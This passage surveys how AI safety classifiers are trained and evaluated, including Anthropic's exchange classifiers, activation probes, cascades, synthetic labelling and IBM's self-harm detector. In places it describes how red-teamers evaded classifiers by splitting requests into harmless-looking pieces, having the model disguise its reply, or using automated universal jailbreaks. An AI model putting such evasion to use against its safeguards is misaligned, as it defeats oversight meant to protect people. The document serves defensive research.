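Karne used labelled examples instead, fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and testing it on others. The results show how easily a classifier can learn the wrong lesson from its training data:

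| Training examples | Recall on indirect requests that Gemma answered | False alarms on indirect harmless requests | False alarms on XSTest | Average recall on 24 other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests as first written | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
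| The same, plus hard negatives | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |

When only the harmful examples were worded indirectly, the model learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless indirect requests mostly fixed this. Adding the hard negatives, which were indirect requests labeled "safe" and taken from a public test of excessive refusals, cancelled the improvement on other tests. Combining the hard negatives with the harmful requests in their original wording did more damage, cutting recall on indirect requests to 4%.

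According to Karne, the classifier learns to use any style that appears under only one label as a shortcut, so both harmful and harmless examples should cover every style. False alarms remain on harmless prompts with alarming words. Adding matched examples of these prompts, along with a penalty for changing the original model's scores on harmless text, halved the false alarm rate on XSTest to 4.8%, still well above the original 0.4%.

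### What the prompt reveals about the reply

Training on more styles helps only if the text the classifier receives contains enough information to identify the harm, and a disguised reply may not. Cunningham and colleagues found that testers got past Anthropic's older pair of prompt and output classifiers in two ways. Some broke a request into harmless-looking pieces to hide it from the prompt classifier. Others had the main model disguise its reply, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could have understood it without the prompt.

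An output classifier gives a reply the same score whatever the prompt was, so no threshold can solve this problem. Anthropic's exchange classifier checks the prompt by itself and then, after each batch of tokens, checks the prompt together with the reply so far. If the prompt sets up a disguise, the classifier can see how it works. If the prompt splits a request into scattered pieces, the main model often has to put them together in its reply, where the classifier can detect the request. Cunningham and colleagues reused their prompt classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, so they didn't need to train a new model.

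Disguises can also make the main model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to harmless graduate-level science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker might find a disguise that lowers accuracy less, so this effect offers partial protection at best.

Including the prompt can also cause errors. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, includes a test of its best guard model with and without the prompt. For replies to harmful prompts, removing the prompt raised the share of harmful replies that the model labelled safe from 16% to 26%, but lowered the share of safe replies that it labelled harmful from 4% to 1%. The prompt supplied useful context, but the model also used it as a shortcut, as Llama Guard did with blank replies.

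A model may also fail to use the context it is given. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models as safety classifiers in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. The models seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they had learned in training.

### Cascades

To reduce the compute needed for the exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade. The first classifier uses little compute and checks every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a second classifier, which is more accurate but uses more compute, and which decides whether to block them. The first classifier's threshold can be low because a false alarm there leads only to a second check.

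If the cheap classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap one escalates a share e of traffic, then

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first model used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. On average, the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second model on everything, with the first model accounting for 77% of that. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

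As with OpenAI's small classifiers, harmful exchanges that the first stage misses never reach the second. If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches only about 90%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests.

The two-threshold system that Kramár and colleagues tested is also a cascade, and it could match Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at about a fiftieth of the cost.

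### Training a probe to follow a reply

Checking every exchange with even a small language model takes a lot of compute, so Anthropic's later system uses a probe for that stage. For a main model the size of Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe that reads activations from every layer needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

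At each token t, the probe calculates a weighted sum of the main model's activations ψ and converts it to a probability of harm with the function σ, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

probability of harm = σ(zₜ)

Training adjusts the weights W and the constant b. A single token can produce a misleadingly high score, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of the latest M tokens, with M = 16:

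z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

A probe can miss attacks if it averages over too much text. In experiments by Kramár and colleagues, a probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because harmless text diluted the signal. Their selected probe, which used the highest average over any ten-token window, missed 3%. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe did worse when the window was too long. In live use, they replace the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

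A further difficulty is that each training label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge the reply as it appears. A harmful reply and a harmless one might begin with the same innocent paragraph. Ordinary training would tell the probe that this paragraph is harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and push its score towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

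loss = Σ wₜ × error(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here y is the label for the whole exchange, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. The sum in the lower formula runs over all scored tokens s. The setting τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and the team used τ = 1.

Suppose the smoothed scores at three points in a reply are −4, −2 and 3. The last score gets 99% of the weight. If the reply is harmful, the loss is 0.07, compared with 2.06 if all three points counted equally, so the probe is barely penalized for treating the innocent opening as innocent. If the reply is harmless, the loss is 3.03 instead of 1.06. This heavier penalty suits live use, where a single false alarm is enough to interrupt a reply.

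Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from paid testers whose work they had kept out of training. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used smoothing, weighting and activations from every layer. Removing smoothing or weighting made the probe worse, and removing both made it worse still. The full probe did almost as well as a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

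### Combining a probe with a text classifier

Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging the scores of two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights on the same data they used to report the result, which inflates it somewhat, but equal weights did nearly as well.

The reason is that averaging cancels errors only to the extent that the classifiers make different ones. If two equally good classifiers have random errors with variance s² and correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their average is

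s² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two classifiers' scores removes 5% of the variance when their correlation is 0.9 and 25% when it is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe probably adds information because it uses the main model's internal processing instead of the finished text.

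In Karne's study, the best single detector missed 153 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording. With false alarms held at 1%, flagging a request when either of two detectors flagged it never did better than this, and averaging the two detectors' scores did better for only one of 21 pairs, which missed 133 requests.

The two studies may be compatible. Anthropic's probe was nearly as good as its text classifier, whereas Karne's probes missed 259 and 270 of the 344 requests, so averaging them with a much better detector could easily have given worse results than that detector alone. Karne also tested general-purpose detectors on prompts, while Cunningham and colleagues tested exchanges in a single domain with classifiers they had trained for it. Karne does show that a probe and a text classifier can miss the same kind of text, so an operator should measure how much combining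 them helps on softly worded text too.

### Constitutional Classifiers++ in testing and use

The final system uses the probe on every exchange. If the score is high enough, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange too, and the final score is

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(text classifier)

Cunningham and colleagues trained the text classifiers on synthetic data written to follow a "constitution", a list of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then paid people to find universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on many harmful questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if, for more than five of eight test questions, it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

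| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost relative to older pair | Flag rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

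Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system needs roughly 1% of the computing that Claude Opus 4 does.

The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are small. If the older pair and the exchange classifier were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. For the final system compared with the older pair, the figure is about 15%. The three newer systems, which all judge exchanges, had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts in total. If they were only as robust as the older pair, a split at least that favourable to them would occur between 4% and 5% of the time, so the combined results are better evidence for judging exchanges than any single comparison.

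These calculations assume that the attempts were equally threatening, which is doubtful. The main model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Before testing the cascade, the team also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward and stopped deducting testers' attempts from a limited credit. Ending the deductions could lower the rate of vulnerabilities by encouraging careless attempts, while the higher maximum reward could raise it.

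The results on how long attacks took are mixed. Testers reported spending 100 hours on the one attack that got answers to all eight questions past the exchange classifier, compared with an average of 27 hours for four such attacks on the older pair. Nobody in the reward programme found such an attack on the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing, but its one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

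The 0.05% flag rate comes from a month of shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic's figure of an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries compares the flag rate with the 0.38% reported for the original Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of those classifiers flagged 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The two intermediate systems flagged less than the final one.

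The flag rate also includes any harmful exchanges that the system caught, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. That is low, but the precision is unknown. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, four out of five flags would be false alarms.

Anthropic designed, ran and graded these tests, although many of the testers were outsiders. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers, using substantial effort and automated tools. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) also reports an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. A low success rate among paid testers therefore does not guarantee that the classifiers will stop a well-equipped attacker.

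The results also cover only one narrow kind of harm, detailed instructions for making a weapon. Such instructions are easier to define than encouragement of self-harm, which can do damage without any technical information. The grading ignored answers with less than half as much detail as an unguarded model's. That standard is reasonable for weapons but poor for harms that a single sentence can cause.

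The design also makes the whole system depend on one version of the main model. When Anthropic replaces Claude Sonnet 4.5, it can keep the text classifier but needs a new probe, because an update can shift the old probe's scores. The probe supplies more than half of the final score and decides which exchanges the text classifier checks, so a badly set threshold could let harmful exchanges past both.

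## Studies of labels and synthetic training data

Retraining a text classifier or refitting a probe after a model update requires labelled examples. Harmful outputs are the hardest to collect because models with safety training seldom produce them. The Llama Guard dataset contains 96 self-harm responses. If one reply in 10,000 were harmful, finding 96 harmful replies by random sampling would mean labelling about 960,000 replies. At a minute each, this would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

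Inan and colleagues built their dataset from opening prompts in an Anthropic dataset. They discarded the original replies and had an internal version of Meta's Llama write new ones, some cooperative and some not. Just over half of the new responses were unsafe. The prompts covered some subjects far more than others, so 4,292 responses concerned criminal planning, about 45 times as many as concerned self-harm.

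Real conversations would be a better guide to what harmful outputs look like in use, but they are private. In the Microsoft study *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn that checking a live classifier's flags by hand exposes users' conversations to reviewers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who describe Anthropic's first generation of these classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*, got harmless training examples from contractors instead of customers' conversations.

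Labelling also takes expertise. Under Llama Guard's policy, if a user expresses an intention to self-harm, any reply without links to health resources is a violation, even if it is supportive. An annotator has to know that rule and recognise a veiled expression of intent. Meta had its in-house red team give every prompt and response a safety label and a category.

### Disagreement between annotators

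Even experts disagree about some replies. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, asked nine language models to translate, summarise or otherwise process harmful texts. Two doctoral researchers independently labelled 600 of the responses as harmful or harmless. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.89:

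alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If about half of the responses were harmful, an alpha of 0.89 means that the two annotators disagreed on roughly 33 of the 600. Some disagreements arose because one annotator didn't know an obscure slur, and others because the two had different thresholds for sexual content. In fewer than 1% of cases, the annotators couldn't tell from the text alone whether a response was harmful, and they labelled these cases harmless. For instance, telling someone to go back to a particular region can be an insult or ordinary advice.

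This level of agreement is probably close to the best an operator can expect, because the annotators had similar backgrounds and Chu and colleagues chose source texts that were severe violations. Even so, annotation for the whole study took more than 300 person-hours.

A common way to clean up labels is to keep only the items on which every annotator agrees, but this removes many of the hard cases. Suppose three annotators label 900 easy replies and 100 hard ones, and each annotator is right 99% of the time on the easy replies and 70% of the time on the hard ones. If their errors are independent, all three will agree on about 873 of the easy replies but only 37 of the hard ones. About three of those 37 will have the wrong label, because all three annotators made the same mistake.

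Classifiers also look better on the cleaned set. A classifier that is right on 99% of easy replies and 60% of hard ones has an accuracy of 95.1% on the full set and 97.4% on the cleaned one. If developers train a classifier on the cleaned set, it gets little training on hard replies, where it needs it most.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

Training on synthetic data avoids much of this labelling. Sharma and colleagues used it to train separate classifiers for prompts and outputs. Cunningham and colleagues later revised this approach, but the version they tested on real traffic covered only chemical weapons.

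The team first wrote a "constitution" listing forbidden and permitted subjects. The forbidden subjects included producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemical agents. The permitted subjects included school chemistry and common medicines. They also included unrelated crimes, such as making fake IDs, because the classifier was meant to detect only chemical weapons content. Adding examples of permitted subjects improved attack detection by more than 40%. A classifier that separates the two kinds of text more cleanly can use a lower threshold without raising more false alarms.

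A language model trained to be helpful but not harmless then wrote requests on these subjects, with harmful and harmless replies to each. Nobody had to label each reply from scratch, because the model had been told which kind to write. The main risk is that a reply won't match its instructions. Even this model sometimes refused, and a refusal labeled "harmful" would train the classifier to flag refusals, so the team used another model to filter them out.

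The team then augmented the data by making altered copies of each example. They translated and paraphrased the examples and applied known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. More kinds of alteration generally led to better detection. An earlier prototype had also used attacks invented by a language model. The team dropped these for the chemical weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples among them were so close to the forbidden subjects that they added noise to the labels.

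The team then fine-tuned two copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The output classifier gives a score s at every token, estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful. During training, the team compared the correct label with a mixture of the current score and the highest score so far:

training score at token t = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The weight ω, which moves the training score toward the highest score in the reply, rose from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. In use, the system stops a reply at the first score above the threshold and can't undo the stop, so the highest score determines whether a reply is stopped. If the scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the final training score is 0.3 when ω is 0 and 0.7 when ω is 1. Using the highest score from the beginning can make training unstable, because only one token's score then affects each adjustment.

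Finally, the team tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms. On WildChat, the false alarm rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points for conversations with several turns and could not exceed 5% for single prompts. The team also allowed a rise of up to 5 points on OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusals.

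With these classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, up from 14% without them. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true rise could be about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

The classifiers block users who ask about chemistry more often than other users, which an operator who watched only the overall refusal rate would miss. On 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% beyond those that Claude itself refused. They also wrongly flagged 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set.

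### Hard negatives in HaloGuard

Many of the subjects on Anthropic's permitted list, such as gardening advice, are far from the boundary with harmful content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a similar method that relies much more on hard negatives. HaloGuard classifies prompts, not outputs. Its rules divide harmful and harmless subjects into 2,940 subcategories, and each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a legitimate purpose. For example, a request about committing arson and a request about investigating it can both contain the word "accelerant".

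Of the 1.26 million prompts in the dataset, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17% are ordinary requests. Astroware applied disguises such as role-play to both harmful and harmless prompts so that the disguise would not predict the label. In an early version, Astroware had translated only the harmful prompts, so the classifier rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Karne found the same problem with indirect wording.

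HaloGuard's smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9% on seven public prompt tests, compared with 87.0% for the best competing model. It missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. At those rates, if 1% of prompts were harmful, fewer than one in five flagged prompts would be harmful.

The comparison can't show how much the hard negatives helped, because the competing models also differ in size, base model and training data. The tests may also favour HaloGuard, because four of the seven come from collections whose training portions Astroware used as style guides for its synthetic prompts. HaloGuard's lead was largest on two of these four, ToxicChat and the WildGuard test, but it did worse than several competitors on a third, Aegis.

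Astroware re-examined 1,420 of its models' apparent errors and concluded that 51.5% were mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. One benchmark labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Correcting these labels cut the smaller model's measured rate of missed harm from 9.5% to 3.1%. But Astroware judged the cases by its own rules, so some of the "mistakes" are differences in policy. It also re-examined only the cases where its models disagreed with the benchmark, so a model's answer still counted as correct when the model and the benchmark were both wrong.

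A multilingual evaluation found a bigger weakness. The smaller model wrongly flagged 69% of safe prompts in Indic languages such as Hindi, compared with 22% in English. Astroware attributes the Indic result to limited training data. Some of the models that translated the prompts had refused to translate harmful ones, which again left too few harmful examples.

### Labelling behaviour instead of harm

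Some harms are difficult to label even with unlimited time and money. If a chatbot says "I missed you", one user may find it funny and another may become more dependent on the chatbot, and the effect may appear only after weeks of conversation. Labeling psychological harm would therefore require information about the user that the reply doesn't contain.

Akpinar and colleagues instead label eight chatbot behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm. Four are claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human life history. The others are encouraging the user's attachment to the chatbot, presenting it as a replacement for people, promising unconditional agreement, and helping to violate someone's privacy. An annotator can usually recognise these behaviours in a single reply, and the operator can change how the chatbot behaves. However, the study doesn't test whether the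 behaviours predict harm to users.

For each of eight behaviours, the team generated 1,000 single prompts and longer scenarios designed to provoke it, and gave them to three chatbots. A general-purpose language model then checked each reply three times for each behaviour, and the majority verdict became the label. This produced 47,062 replies with 373,873 labels. Only 2.7% of the labels were positive, partly because each prompt targeted one behaviour.

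The judge's three verdicts were unanimous for 86.8% of the labels. The team also kept the roughly 49,000 others, nearly five times the number of positive labels.

One person then labelled 644 of the replies for some of the behaviours, giving 2,959 human labels. The behaviours were rare, so the team chose cases to include enough positives. The judge matched 92.4% of the human labels, ranging from 83.1% to 98.9% across behaviours. These figures may not hold for ordinary replies because the cases were not drawn at random.

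The team trained two kinds of small classifier on the judge's labels. They also built a cascade in which the simpler one, a logistic regression on embeddings, selects cases for the judge. The cascade reports a behaviour only if both agree. These are the results on human-labelled replies kept out of training, averaged over the eight behaviours:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Fewer calls to the judge |
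|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.3% | 74.2% | 74.4% | 100% |
| Small neural network | 79.6% | 70.9% | 70.8% | 100% |
| Judge alone | 80.1% | 77.9% | 77.1% | 0% |
| Cascade | 86.0% | 76.1% | 79.1% | 73% |

The test set held only about 190 replies, so the small differences in F1 are uncertain. The reduction in calls is clearer. On 10,066 chatbot replies from WildChat, the cascade made 97.1% fewer calls than the judge alone. The behaviours are much rarer in ordinary conversations, so the first stage passes on fewer cases.

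That saving came with no measure of accuracy, since nobody had labelled the WildChat replies for these behaviours. The reported flag rates also don't fit the design. The cascade should flag only replies that the judge flags too, but it flagged 1.5% of replies while the judge alone flagged 0.4%. Random variation between the judge's verdicts could explain a small difference, but probably not one this large.

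A gap in synthetic training data can affect how well classifiers work in use. The team had left role-play out of the training prompts. When they tested the detectors on conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, the judge flagged claims to have a body in 26.7% of replies, far more than the trained classifiers did. About three quarters of those replies contained stage directions between asterisks, such as a description of a hug. Either the judge was counting fiction as literal claims or the classifiers were missing real examples, and it would take more human labels to determine which.

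### How automatic labels err

Chu and colleagues used their 600 human-labelled responses to test moderation tools. The first Llama Guard and Google's Perspective API, which was built for online comments, were less than 73% accurate. Llama Guard 2 and 3 reached about 80%, and OpenAI's Moderation API reached 81%. Chu and colleagues then used the Moderation API to label all roughly 110,000 responses in their main experiment. At 81% accuracy, about 21,000 labels would be wrong.

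The Moderation API labelled 28% of all the responses harmful, but only 4% of those from Llama 3, so it can't have produced many false positives for that model. If its false-positive rate was similarly low for the other models, most of its errors were harmful responses it missed, and the true share of harmful responses was closer to 40%.

A human check can fail to reveal such misses. To build their collection of harmful texts, Chu and colleagues generated 2,500 candidates and kept the 1,357 that the Moderation API flagged. Annotators checked 400 of the flagged texts and agreed that all were harmful. This shows that the API's flags were reliable, but not how much harmful text it missed, because Chu and colleagues do not report checking the 1,143 discarded texts.

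Some labelling errors come from a reply's form. For example, a chatbot may apologise that it can't translate an insult and then offer a "polite" version that is still harmful. A labelling tool that searches for refusal phrases would count that reply as safe. Chu and colleagues also found automatic labels too unreliable for experiments that varied the length and position of harmful passages, so they had people label those responses.

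Prompt checks were also less reliable on long texts. With Llama Guard 3 checking prompts, GPT-5.2 produced no harmful translations when harmful passages were submitted alone, but 76% of the same passages led to harmful translations when surrounded by news articles. Checking the text in pieces of at most 300 words reduced this to 3%, which suggests that developers who label long replies automatically should split them first.

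Automatic checks can also discard good data. In a small trial for HaloGuard, a language model checked whether Amharic translations had kept the harmful intent of the originals. It rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, so Astroware turned the check off for several African languages.

### Whether classifiers inherit a labeller's mistakes

A classifier trained on another model's labels need not copy all of its mistakes. Suppose that the labelling model reverses a random share e of the labels. If p is the probability that a text is harmful, the probability that its label says "harmful" is

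e + (1 − 2e) × p

If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a text that is 80% likely to be harmful gets the label "harmful" 74% of the time. For any error rate below 50%, a text gets the label "harmful" more than half the time exactly when it is more than 50% likely to be harmful. A classifier with enough examples can therefore learn the right dividing line from faulty labels, although its confidence scores will be inaccurate.

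If the labelling model consistently makes the same mistake, such as passing harmful replies that open with an apology, more data will only teach the classifier to repeat it. Akpinar and colleagues asked the same model three times, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

Their results suggest that the logistic regression inherited only some of the judge's errors. Requiring both to agree raised precision from 80% to 86%, while recall fell by only about two points. If the logistic regression had copied all of the judge's false alarms, this requirement would have removed none of them. The team had also used human labels to set the thresholds, which can correct a general tendency to flag too much or too little, but not a failure to detect one kind of reply.

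A classifier can also inherit a definition of harm from its starting model. Sharma and colleagues got better results starting from a raw language model than from one with safety training. They suspect that safety training had taught the second model broader ideas of harm, such as treating any discussion of explosives as dangerous, which conflicted with the classifier's narrower rules.

Inherited mistakes are easy to miss if the same model labelled both the training and test data. Even a small test set with human labels can reveal a consistent mistake if it includes the kinds of text that the labelling model handles poorly. The risk is greater when a classifier retrains on its own labels, as the next section describes.

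### What active learning can save

When human labels are scarce, developers can use active learning to choose which items people label. They use the current classifier to select the items most likely to improve it, often those with scores near the threshold. People label these items, the developers retrain the classifier, and the cycle repeats. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's moderation system. Sharma and colleagues credit the paper with identifying the importance of active learning for moderation.

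In the earlier example of 10,000 replies, 100 of them harmful, labelling the 189 replies that the classifier flagged would find 90 harmful ones. Finding 90 by labelling replies at random would take about 9,000 labels, or 48 times as many.

But the classifier already catches those examples. The 10 it misses are among the 9,811 unflagged replies, where random sampling needs about 980 labels to find each one. If five of them were among the 200 unflagged replies with the highest scores, labelling those 200 would find all five, at 40 labels each. The other five might have very low scores because their wording is evasive, and a method that selects uncertain examples would miss them. This is a serious limitation for guard models, which are often highly confident even when they are wrong.

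Active learning also can't replace a random sample for measuring recall. Labelling only high-scoring replies makes recall look better than it is, because the harmful replies that the classifier scored lowest are never counted. An operator could label every flagged reply and a random one in 20 of the rest, counting each randomly sampled reply 20 times. In the example, this would take about 680 labels, but the sample would have a 60% chance of containing none of the 10 misses.

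Reusing old labels can save work too, even if they follow a different policy. Inan and colleagues found that Llama Guard fine-tuned on 20% of the ToxicChat training data matched an ordinary Llama 2 model fine-tuned on all of it. Adding two to four examples of each category to Llama Guard's instructions, without retraining, raised its area under the precision-recall curve on OpenAI's moderation dataset from 0.847 to 0.872. An operator whose policy has changed could therefore add a few well-chosen examples to the instructions while people label enough new replies for retraining.

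## Records of real conversations

The most realistic way to test a guardrail is to run it on people's real conversations with a chatbot, but companies seldom publish the results. IBM is an exception. It reported that its self-harm detector did very well in testing but missed most of the harmful messages in the company's own chatbot logs.

### A self-harm detector on company logs

*Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a self-harm detector, a small neural network that classifies text from its embeddings. Zhang and Ren trained and tested it on 40,000 Reddit posts, counting those from the SuicideWatch forum as self-harm content and those from a forum for teenagers as harmless. They then ran it on 20,000 messages from IBM's internal logs, which mix users' prompts with chatbots' replies.

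The published percentages for the logs fit only one set of counts:

| | Reddit test posts | IBM logs | IBM logs, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share harmful | about 49% | 0.45% (89 messages) | 0.45% (89 messages) |
| Recall | 96.03% | 35.96% (32 caught) | 93.26% (83 caught) |
| False-positive rate | 1.77% | 0.37% (74 false alarms) | 0.09% (18 false alarms) |
| Precision | 98.13% | 30.19% | 82.18% |

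Recall and precision both fell by about two thirds, but for different reasons. Recall fell because the detector had become worse at recognising self-harm content, missing 57 of the 89 harmful messages. Precision fell even though the detector was less likely to flag a harmless message than in testing, because the logs contained 224 harmless messages for every harmful one, compared with about one for one on Reddit.

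If the detector had kept its detection and false alarm rates from testing, it would have caught about 85 of the 89 harmful messages and raised about 352 false alarms. Its precision would then have been 20%, lower than the 30% it actually had. If half of the logged messages had been harmful, the detector would have had a precision of 99% at its actual rates on the logs, but it would still have missed nearly two thirds of the harmful messages. An operator who watched only precision would misjudge the detector in both cases.

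Zhang and Ren's figures suggest that missed harm is a bigger problem than false refusals, because the detector wrongly flagged only about one harmless message in 270. They nevertheless write that false refusals make such detectors almost unusable. How much each error matters depends on how the system responds to a flag. IBM's guardrail system can answer a question about self-harm with supportive information, and sending this to someone who doesn't need it is a much smaller error than failing to send it to someone who does.

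### Machine wording or unfamiliar subjects

Zhang and Ren suggest that the decline happened because language models write differently from people and because people talk to chatbots about far more subjects than the two Reddit forums covered.

To test the first explanation, they had a small language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Recall fell from 96.03% to 69.85%, while the false-positive rate barely changed. They argue that the paraphrases kept their meaning because more than 98% of them scored above 0.8 for similarity to the originals. But a high score doesn't guarantee the same meaning. In one of their examples, which scored 0.86, a teenager worries about revealing their age online, and the paraphrase adds that the writer has considered "just disappearing". The detector flagged the paraphrase. Nobody relabelled the paraphrases, so some of the detector's apparent errors may have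 been reasonable classifications of texts whose meaning had changed.

A second IBM dataset, which separates users' questions from chatbots' answers, also casts doubt on machine wording as the main cause. Its published rates imply that the detector caught 1 of 8 harmful questions and 10 of 16 harmful answers. The samples are tiny, but they provide no evidence that harmful text was harder to detect when a machine wrote it.

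To test the second explanation, Zhang and Ren added logged messages to the training data. They ran the original detector on the logs, had people check what it flagged, and put a selection of the false alarms into a third class called "neutral". They then trained a new detector (the retrained detector in the table) on equal numbers of self-harm posts, teenagers' posts and neutral messages, and counted the last two classes as harmless. Another version, trained without the teenagers' posts, caught 85 of the 89 harmful messages and raised 28 false alarms.

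This kind of retraining can take a lot of checking. About 13,300 of the 40,000 training examples, or a third, were false alarms. At the false-alarm rate measured on the logs, the original detector would have had to process about 3.6 million harmless messages to produce that many.

The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Zhang and Ren don't say whether they kept the 20,000 test messages apart from the logs that supplied the false alarms. If the two overlapped, the new detector was trained on some of the test messages and their correct labels. Overlap could explain the drop in false alarms, but not the rise in recall, because Zhang and Ren added only harmless examples to the training data. They don't explain why recall rose. Perhaps the original detector had mostly learned to tell the two forums apart, and the new examples made it rely more on what the text said.

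Zhang and Ren also made the task easier by keeping only the messages on which all five annotators agreed. The published results contain errors. The paper reports the original detector's F1 on the logs as 16.42%, but the stated precision and recall give 32.8%, exactly twice as much. In the smaller dataset, the rates imply 16 harmful answers before retraining and 6 afterwards, although the set of answers should be the same. The counts for the 20,000 logged messages are consistent, so they are more reliable evidence.

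The retrained detector had low precision and recall on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset. Zhang and Ren blame the benchmarks, which contain few self-harm cases and some doubtful labels. That may be part of the reason, but a detector fitted to one company's logs could also do badly on other people's conversations for the same reason the Reddit detector did badly on IBM's.

### Errors in other records

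Real traffic lowered the false-positive rate of IBM's detector, but it can also raise false-positive rates. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, a jailbreak detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmful and harmless prompts. They set its threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. The same threshold flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat, depending on the main model. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rate closer to 5%, but the detector then missed large shares of some types of jailbreak.

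A more recent study, *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), covers 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, half from September 2025 and half from December. Ash has a separate classifier that checks users' messages for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. To find what it missed, the researchers had a language model judge every conversation four times, and clinicians reviewed those that the judge flagged but the classifier didn't. The clinicians confirmed 80 misses. In 77 of these, the chatbot itself had given the user crisis resources.

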